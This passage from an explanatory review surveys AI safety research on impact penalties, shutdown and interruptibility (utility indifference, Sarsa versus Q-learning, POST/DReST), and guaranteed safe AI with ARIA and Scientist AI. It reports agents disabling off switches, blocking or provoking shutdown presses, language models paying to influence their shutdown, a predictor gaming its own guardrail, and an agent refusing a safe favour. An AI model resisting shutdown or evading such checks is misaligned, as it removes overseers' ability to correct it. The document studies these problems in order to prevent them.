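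The 2020 future-tasks experiments added puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes on the way. With two boxes, an ordinary agent trapped both in every episode, as did an agent rewarded for reversibility. An agent using the exact future-tasks method trapped neither. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent that approximated it with a neural network trapped about one box per episode, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

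### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, introduced a much harder test. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. There are also fragile green patterns nearby, and disturbing them does not affect the reward. After each episode, the program compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent. The side-effect score is roughly how much the cells would have to be moved to turn one arrangement into the other. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 points to this score.

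Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids, so they had to approximate. They first recorded what the agent saw during 100,000 random steps, then trained a network to compress each view into a single number, which they used as the only extra reward function. They trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could attain. They then froze the second network and trained the agent with the PPO algorithm on the task reward minus the penalty. The table compares the result with PPO without a penalty.

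| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Task reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near sources of random new cells | 39% | 111% |

The extra reward function had no connection with green cells, so these are real reductions in damage that nobody had listed. They are far from complete, and performance fell on the third task, where the agent took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO. An agent given a cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. Near the random sources, where the board changes by itself, it usually earned no reward.

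In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same eight levels used for training. In a separate test on the easy task, side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but AUP still caused fewer than PPO, even when every episode used a new level. The extra training raised the computation from 6 to 8 GPU-hours per run. Using four or eight extra reward functions worked worse than using one, whereas the small grids had shown the opposite, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They warned that developers "should not blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

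### Inaction, chance and the size of the penalty

Every baseline that involves doing nothing relies on inaction being a reasonable default. A robot driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing. With a one-step baseline, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley add that the robot might judge letting go of the wheel to be the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline only separates what the agent causes from what would happen anyway, and was never meant to be safe. A better default for a car would be to follow the road, but they acknowledge that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

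A cautious agent may also fail to prevent a disaster. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet is an enormous impact. Their solution uses two AIs, each of which calculates one of the coordinates for aiming the laser. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can supply its coordinate and still count as low-impact. The solution fails if the AIs can observe that both are running.

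Random events cause a different difficulty. Suppose a visitor entering the room has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase. The robot should not interfere when the visitor would have broken it, and should not break it in the other 90% of cases. To distinguish these cases, the penalty has to compare the robot's action with what this particular visitor would have done. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this in the real world.

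The weight on the penalty, *λ*, matters as much as the penalty's definition. In the small grids used to test AUP, any *λ* above 1 kept the agent from finishing, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other option. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving at high values. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering *λ* until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure and thought it unsafe, because one small adjustment might take a very capable AI from doing nothing to doing something catastrophic. In the grids, a fairly wide range of *λ* values was both safe and useful, but this is weak evidence against their worry because the grids contained few ways to do harm.

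### From gridworlds to language-model agents

After SafeLife, the review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found the first results promising for some kinds of side effect but important challenges unsolved. A second review, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), still described low impact as hard to formalise. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the AUP paper in a wider study of agents that seek power. The original papers also made the practical obstacles clear. Relative reachability needs the distance between every pair of states, and AUP needs the attainable value of goals that the agent is not pursuing, but nobody can calculate either exactly for an agent that edits files and sends email.

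The closest recent application changes this part of the design. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace attainable values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

*U*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|

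*U* is the agent's own rating of the action, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is an overseer's score and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a cautious default. Nobody has to guess *λ*, because it rises after each violation and falls after each safe step, at rates that steer the long-run share of violations towards a target.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for 13 kinds of unethical behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each responsible for a concern such as honesty or preventing harm. The default was the available action with the fewest violations. One game, played ten times for 100 steps in each setting, gave these averages:

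| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths with no clear loss of reward, while the strictest lost most of the agent's gain over the default. Violation rates also stayed near their targets in a code-editing test. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate cannot exceed the target if the default never causes a violation and the system learns after each step whether one occurred. The guarantee is loose over short runs. If a *λ* of 1 were enough to force the default everywhere, the bound after 100 steps would be 11 percentage points above the target. Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

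This method borrows its idea and replaces AUP's theorem with a new guarantee. The overseers judge the current action, so the penalty no longer measures which options the agent has closed off. Because the violations come from a list of 13 categories, the test does not show whether the method prevents harms that nobody listed.

Other recent work mostly measures side effects instead of penalising them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly studied the side effects of language-model agents at the evaluation stage. In ToolEmu, for example, a language model imitates the agent's tools so that risky actions have no real consequences. POLAR (2026) works while the agent is in use and blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. This resembles the older reversibility penalty, but it forbids the action instead of penalising it. *Discovering Agentic Safety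 Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* turns gridworld problems such as the box in the corner into office tasks, including a database migration, without telling the agent what would be dangerous.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes how an explicit penalty for harm affects language-model agents. In its tests, one agent can ask another for a favour that bypasses the normal review of a change. When the score included a penalty for harm and the agents received repeated feedback about it, some found safer ways to help, such as granting narrower permissions. Others made no change at all, in one case refusing a favour that had been safe. Without any penalty, keeping a reviewer available throughout cut the rate of such favours from 54% to zero and raised the share of tasks completed by the agents asking for help from 54% to 93%.

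## Agents that accept interruption and shutdown

An impact penalty protects an off switch only indirectly. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent left its switch alone only when it had a perfect model of its surroundings. Other researchers have designed agents specifically to accept interruption or shutdown. Several of these designs have not been built, but one theorem covers a learning algorithm that was already in wide use. In 2026, a team trained two small language models using another of the designs.

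### A button and two rewards

A robot that earns points for its work earns none after it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and they treat the off button as the smallest case worth studying. They want the agent to shut down when someone presses the button, but not to prevent or cause the press. Any helper program or successor it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should do its task as well as it can.

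The obvious design gives the agent its ordinary task reward if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, or 9 if the agent spends time interfering with the button. People press the button half the time if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent can lower that to 10% by blocking the button, or raise it to 90% by provoking people. The table gives the agent's average score for each choice.

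| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent that can earn 10 by continuing its task will block the shutdown button if shutting down earns nothing. If shutting down earns 20, the agent has an incentive to get people to press the button, and might deliberately cause harm so that they do. A reward of 10 removes both incentives because it equals the value of continuing, but that value changes as events unfold. If a stroke of luck raises it to 50, a reward of 10 is far too small to keep the agent from blocking the button.

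### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making an AI indifferent to whether people stop it. The paper imagines a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the guard or the explosives. Soares and colleagues turned a variation of the idea into a formula. The agent's utility after an action *a* is

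*U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button, and *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if somebody does

where *U*<sub>N</sub> is the utility of the task, *U*<sub>S</sub> is the utility of shutting down properly, and

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

The first term of *f* compensates the agent for the task utility it loses, and the second subtracts what it expected to gain from shutting down. Both branches then have the same expected utility, whatever the agent does and however its prospects change. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't give up any task utility to change the chance of a press.

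The same proof shows where the design fails. Until someone presses the button, the agent values each plan as if nobody ever will. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and an extra hour's work would make the machines stop when people shut the agent down. That work is useful only if someone presses the button, so the agent skips it, however dangerous the machines would be if they kept running. The agent also has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during a shutdown.

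The agent can also gain by "managing the news". In Soares and colleagues' example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points from just watching. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average score without a press is 10, and the formula also gives the agent 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 points instead of 5. In a more complex world, it might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail.

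Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the second fault, but they saw the first as central to the method. They also pointed out that someone has to define *U*<sub>S</sub>. On the building site, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the half-finished building would keep part of the agent running for days. They concluded that the shutdown problem was "wide-open". The lack of an implementation matters little here, because they studied the problem as a toy model, did not expect anyone to install the formula in a real machine, and needed only a few lines of algebra to find the faults.

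### Interruptions and learning

The agents in these proofs know the probabilities from the start. An agent that learns by trial and error has a further problem, because it also learns from every interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half of the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. The average reward for fetching a box is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers still want the boxes fetched.

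Their remedy begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, not as an event in its world. During the interruption, the agent follows a policy the designers chose, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. This resembles the handover to a mentor in Ebtekar and Cohen's design, except that the designers decide what triggers the interruption. Whether the agent then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates.

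Q-learning and another standard algorithm, Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here *s*′ is the next state and *γ* is the weight on future reward. Suppose the best action in the next state is worth 1, and an interruption forces the agent to take one worth 0. Q-learning still uses 1 in the target, because it always uses the value of the best action. Sarsa uses 0, the value of the action the agent actually takes, so it learns to assign lower values to states where people interrupt the agent.

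Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a world of two states. Staying in the first earns 0.9 per step, while moving on earns 1 per step but exposes the agent to interruptions. With *γ* at 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving on is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if at least half of the attempts to interrupt succeed. Sarsa therefore learns to stay, while Q-learning learns to move on. Sarsa also becomes safe with a small change, which is to compute its target using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one forced on it.

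The theorem describes long-run behaviour in a finite world where the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. If every interruption succeeded from the start, the agent might never explore the places where people stop it, so the proof lets some interruptions fail, at a rate that shrinks over time. On one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, pressing the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps, which would be a flaw in an emergency stop.

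Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an ideal, incomputable agent that learns any deterministic computable world. They leave open whether all policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's policy directly, can be made safe so easily. This question has since become more important because PPO, an algorithm common in RLHF, is a policy-search method.

### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld to test for this behaviour. The agent walks down a corridor towards a goal worth 50 points. One square has a 50% chance of holding the agent there for the rest of the episode, where it loses a point per step, so an interrupted episode ends at −100. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption. The hidden performance function counts only the episodes without an interruption, so the detour earns no credit.

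*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two agents trained in a gridworld. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed the interruption, while A2C, which searches for a policy directly, learned to disable it. The theory would lead one to expect this, but the match is loose because the gridworld traps the agent on a square, whereas the theorem assumes that the interruption overrides the agent's choice of action.

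Thornley and colleagues add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown. An agent might still learn some other goal and avoid shutdown to achieve it.

### No preference about length

The earlier theorems assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Such an agent nearly always has some reason to hasten or delay the pressing of the shutdown button. Elliott Thornley proposes dropping this assumption and training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition abbreviated to POST. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown, so the agent cares how well it does before shutdown but has no preference about when shutdown happens.

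Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. Suppose an agent can collect 1 or 2 coins in a short run, or 3 in a long one. If it prefers 2 coins to 1 and is indifferent between the long run and the short run with 2 coins, it must prefer the long run to the short run with 1 coin. A POST agent also prefers 2 coins to 1 in a short run, but it has no preference between either of these and the long run, so no single utility function can describe it. Thornley and colleagues define these terms by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

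In practice, a POST agent rarely knows when shutdown will come, so it chooses between gambles. Suppose it has an even chance of running for one hour, scoring 5, or for two hours, scoring 10. By resisting shutdown, it could raise the chance of the second hour to 90%, but the effort would lower both scores by 1. An agent that maximises its expected score would resist, because its average would rise from 7.5 to 8.5. A POST agent should compare the plans separately for each length. Resisting scores 4 instead of 5 if it runs for one hour and 9 instead of 10 if it runs for two, so it does not resist.

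*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that POST and some further conditions together imply that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. To conclude that the agent will not resist shutdown, the argument also needs the agent to lose something by resisting. It does not rule out resistance if the agent could avoid shutdown without losing anything.

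### Rewarding an agent for varying its choices

POST comes with a training method, called DReST. The agent plays the same small world many times in a row without being able to tell the runs apart. A coin worth *c* earns

*λ*<sup>*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

*i* is the number of the current run, *N* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths on offer, *m* is the most the agent could have collected at the length it chose, and *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *λ* at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 times the usual reward for a third long run and 1.11 times for a short one. It would do best to alternate, but it can't tell which run it is in, so it has to randomise. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward chooses each length equally often and collects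 as many coins as possible at each.

They tested the method in nine gridworlds. In the main one, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each. Their neutrality score is 1 when the agent chooses the two run lengths equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. DReST agents scored 0.99 and ordinary agents 0.20. Usefulness, the share of available coins the agent collected at the length it chose, was 0.90 with DReST and 0.94 without.

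These agents used a table of probabilities instead of a neural network. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved to deep reinforcement learning with PPO and A2C. An A2C agent had learned to disable its off switch in the older gridworld. In unseen gridworlds, training with DReST instead of an ordinary reward raised usefulness by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. The team had not expected the improvement, and suspects that acting at random keeps the agents from memorising their training worlds. Neutrality was about 0.75 with both algorithms, clearly lower than in the earlier study.

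*Towards shutdownable agents*, the team's online write-up, adds newer results for two 8-billion-parameter language models. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options, two short and two long, with one good and one bad option of each length. The team then tested the models on new tasks of the same kind and on 500 prompts of a different kind, which let a model accept a lower score at every length in exchange for a better chance of a later shutdown.

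| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before / after | Llama-3.1-8B, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing a long option | 99.5% / 48.7% | 78.9% / 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% / 30% | 42% / 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% / 1% | 53% / 0% |

The training never included a choice about giving something up to influence shutdown, so the lower two rows are evidence that the trained behaviour carries over in the direction Thornley's theorem predicts. It carries over only in part, because an agent that met the theorem's condition would never make that trade. The Llama model also went too far, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. The models only assigned probabilities to labelled options. A fairer test would give an agent real tools and a long task, which the team plans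 to try.

The tabular gridworld agents almost exactly implement the optimal policy in the DReST theorem. The language models approximate it less closely, and the further theorem about shutdown applies to them only to the extent that they satisfy its conditions.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method makes agents worse at their work. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100. A perfectly neutral agent picks each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run's reward increases, yet the neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score.

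The DReST paper acknowledges that its usefulness score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the world, where they choose between gambles and can compare plans separately for each length. Nobody has measured this yet, and the paper leaves it to future work. The high usefulness scores are therefore weak evidence of how much work a neutral agent would get done.

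The proposal also leaves unresolved one of Soares and colleagues' original demands, that anything the agent builds should accept shutdown too. A reply in the discussion under the online write-up concedes that POST does not guarantee this, because the agent would create a helper program if doing so looked good enough at every trajectory length. The reply adds that if the agent copied itself, the copies would have the same neutrality, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing.

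### Other theorems from 2025

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. Each action has a version that rejects updates and one that accepts them. Both versions are rewarded with the value the action would have if the agent rejected updates, and the accepting version earns a small bonus. For example, if the agent can refuse updates without penalty, going straight to the goal might be worth 10, and going by way of a button that blocks updates might be worth 9. The agent then goes straight to the goal, because the button route is worth less, and accepts updates, because of the bonus. The transformed agent looks only one step ahead, as in MONA, but its reward for that step already includes the value of later consequences. The write-up on DReST lists this as one of only three shutdown proposals with experimental support, along with safe interruptibility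 and POST.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a safety guarantee that extends to any agents an agent creates. Its design keeps several learned values separate instead of adding them into one score. If the errors in each learned value and in the agent's planning are small enough, the probability of breaking any of the safety conditions stays below a limit. That condition is hard to verify, since a developer would have to show that the learned values are accurate in situations nobody has tested.

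### Written principles and training

Laboratories try to train the same behaviour into their models using written principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should not undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, though it may express disagreement. OpenAI's Model Spec says the model should not adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of its own. *Core Safety Values* states the formal researchers' objection that RLHF and training on written principles merge every norm into a single learned score, so nothing guarantees that a model will obey the off switch when doing so conflicts with its task. Thorstad reviews tests from 2025 in which some leading models often failed to accept shutdown during artificial tasks, though clearer instructions reduced or removed the failures.

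Researchers disagree about whether the trained habit would hold in a new and dangerous situation. Thorstad discusses a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can shut down or settle into any of nine other states. For every reward function that favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for each of the other states gives nine equally likely functions that favour carrying on. If the agent cares enough about the future, it has at most a one in ten chance of shutting down.

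Thorstad rejects the assumption because models learn general concepts. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Thorstad also thinks the formal work neglects how a request to stop can change what an agent prefers to do. A dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when its owner says so. Similarly, a model that respects people's wishes may prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game.

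This is a reasonable account of why written principles might work, but it relies on the model having already learned respect for people's wishes. Thornley's proposal is meant as a backup in case it has not. The proposal assumes that neutrality about the length of a run is easier to train than good values, because a trainer can measure length directly, whereas judging whether a model respects people's wishes is much harder. The DReST team has not yet compared how well the two kinds of training carry over to new situations. Thorstad agrees with Thornley that training should include many more shutdown requests, a practical measure that needs no theorem.

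## Programmes funded to build AI with a proof of safety

Training can make a model more willing to accept shutdown, but a theorem about shutdown applies only if the model has learned the property the theorem assumes. Another approach uses a separate program to check what the AI system proposes to do, and so makes no assumption about what the model has learned. Nobody acts on a proposal without a proof, or at least a numerical bound, showing that it is safe. The British government and several private donors have funded attempts to build such systems.

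### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and described its general form. Its 17 authors include Stuart Russell and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The approach doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or whether anyone understands its inner workings.

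Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance, and they compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Near the bottom of the scale | Near the top |
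|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | Written rules that another AI interprets | A complete formal account of what people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

Several older designs reappear here as possible specifications. For example, a verifier might check that an assistant benefits its user in an assistance game, or that an agent meets Soares and colleagues' conditions for accepting shutdown.

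### A battery on a power grid

Suppose a neural network controls a battery that stores up to 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) for a power grid. The grid operator wants at least 20 MWh in reserve at all times in case a power station fails. Every 15 minutes, the network takes prices and demand forecasts as input and outputs a command to charge or discharge the battery.

The world model has to predict what an order does. If the battery holds *c* MWh and the network orders it to discharge *d*, the model might predict that the battery will then hold between *c* − *d* − 1 and *c* − *d* + 1. The margin of 1 MWh covers losses and inaccurate meters. The model assigns no probabilities within that range, so the proof has to hold for every value in it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour the same way, since nobody can predict it accurately with a model that people can understand.

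The specification is that *c* never falls below 20. The verifier therefore has to show that the network never outputs a discharge above *c* − 21, whatever the prices and forecasts. If so, a battery that starts with at least 20 MWh still has at least 20 MWh after the first step and, by the same argument, after every later step.

Testing a million situations could miss the one where the network breaks the rule. A verifier can instead split the charge into ranges and calculate an upper bound on the discharge the network could order in each. Between 30 and 31 MWh, the limit is 9, so the range passes if the upper bound is 8. Between 22 and 23 MWh, the limit is 1, so the range fails if the upper bound is 3. Either the network really would order that much and needs retraining, or the calculation was too crude and the verifier should try narrower ranges.

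A national grid has too many interacting parts for anyone to find such a simple rule. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme plan from May 2026, Ammann proposes neural certificates for such systems. One type is a function that gives every state of the grid a number. If the number is zero or less in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and no step can take it from zero or less to positive, the grid never becomes unsafe. For the battery, 20 − *c* is such a function. For a whole grid, a second neural network could learn one. Finding it might take a lot of computation, but checking it takes much less.

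Ammann's design for a physical system also includes a runtime monitor and a backup controller. If the network calls for a discharge of 1 MWh and the battery loses 3 MWh, the monitor can detect that the world model is wrong and switch control to the backup controller, which only charges the battery. The monitor can detect the error only after the loss, so the designer would have to keep the reserve somewhat above 20 MWh.

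### When the model is wrong

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. Suppose the battery's gauge shows 20 MWh, but cold weather prevents it from delivering a quarter of that charge. If the model omits temperature, the proof is still correct, but the grid can draw only 15 MWh. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

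They reply first that a model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The battery takes 35,040 steps a year, so the guarantee for a year is about 97% if *ε* is one in a million, but 3% if *ε* is one in 10,000. They also suggest approving a system for a short period and checking it again before renewal. At the higher error rate, the guarantee for one day is 99%, but over 365 days it still falls to 3% unless people use the renewals to correct the model. The formula also needs a value for *ε*, which no proof supplies.

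Their second reply is that an AI can carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough for the plan to work, so an accurate enough model must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI has to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no verifier can use.

Their best argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least has them written down where a regulator can challenge them. Writing the assumptions down doesn't make them true, but an engineer who reads the battery's model can see that temperature is missing.

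The specification can be as hard to get right as the model. "At least 20 MWh" is easy to write, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a model of what each user will do with the advice. If the rule uses a simpler proxy for harm, the chatbot may satisfy the proxy and still give harmful advice, an example of Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also recommend narrower targets, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

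### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put this framework into practice among those with a full published plan. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million.

The original plan had three parts. The first would create a language for world models and specifications, and software to check proofs. The second would use machine learning to help experts build models and to train AI systems that could be verified. The third would try the result in real industries such as energy. ARIA described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade governments to allow powerful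 AI to operate only with such gatekeepers in place.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed for an £18 million award. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. It no longer seemed worthwhile to pay a special team to develop abilities that commercial models would soon have anyway, and ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

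ARIA then changed the programme's applications. It had wanted to show that companies could offer AI through a checked interface that was much safer than a general chatbot, but it wrote that companies were by then already making high-risk AI openly available. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, though the first-round projects continued. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. According to Ammann's revised plan, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

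Formal verification has a good record in computer security. In an earlier programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs rose steeply with the size of the software. ARIA wants AI to write them, and Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

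The outputs ARIA has described so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes. In December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams, on its *Safeguarded AI* page, to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each product. It had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call for the same kind of work. On its programme pages, ARIA doesn't mention any AI controller running in the physical world with a proof from the programme.

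ARIA explained these changes by citing the speed of AI progress and the politics of regulation. It did not cite a failed proof or an inaccurate world model. The original question, whether a capable AI can do useful work in a power grid under a mathematical guarantee, therefore remains largely untested.

### Scientist AI

Bengio founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build a system called Scientist AI. LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's main components.

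In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, Scientist AI is a learned world model that also estimates the risk of each output. Its central part, the Predictor, answers questions with probabilities and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a safety theorem. Co-author Michael Cohen also worked on the pessimistic versions of AIXI, but unlike those agents, the Predictor doesn't maximise reward.

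An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it may pick up the motives of the people who wrote it. Scientist AI would first convert most of its training text into records of who claimed what. If a company writes that its bridge is safe, this would be recorded only as the company's claim. Suppose the bridge was 80% likely to be safe beforehand, and the company would claim safety 99% of the time for a safe bridge and 90% of the time for an unsafe one. By Bayes' rule, the claim raises the probability that the bridge is safe only to 81%.

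The second requirement is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Rewarding a predictor whenever people followed its advice would give it an incentive to manipulate them. The Predictor instead learns to match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data. It can predict what will happen if people read its answer, but training gives it no incentive to bring about one result rather than another.

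Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the same Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm. It divides the odds of harm if the system answers by the odds if it does not, and withholds the answer if the natural logarithm of this ratio exceeds a chosen limit. If answering raises the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the logarithm is about 2.3, so the guardrail would withhold the answer with a limit of 1 but release it with a limit of 3.

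A dangerous Predictor could therefore get its own answers past the guardrail by rating them harmless. Under the theorem's assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a Predictor that remains dangerous despite the guardrail. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible Predictors do this, and that nothing in training favours them.

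The argument depends heavily on how correlated the Predictor's errors are. If a disaster required wrong answers to 100 questions, and each answer had an independent one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster would be 10<sup>−100</sup>. If a single bias made the Predictor underestimate harm on all 100 questions, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The bound also includes a term for how common dangerous Predictors are among those that fit the training objective equally well, and someone would have to estimate that term for a real neural network. Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem also relied on counting the possible results of training, but there the dangerous results outnumbered the safe ones.

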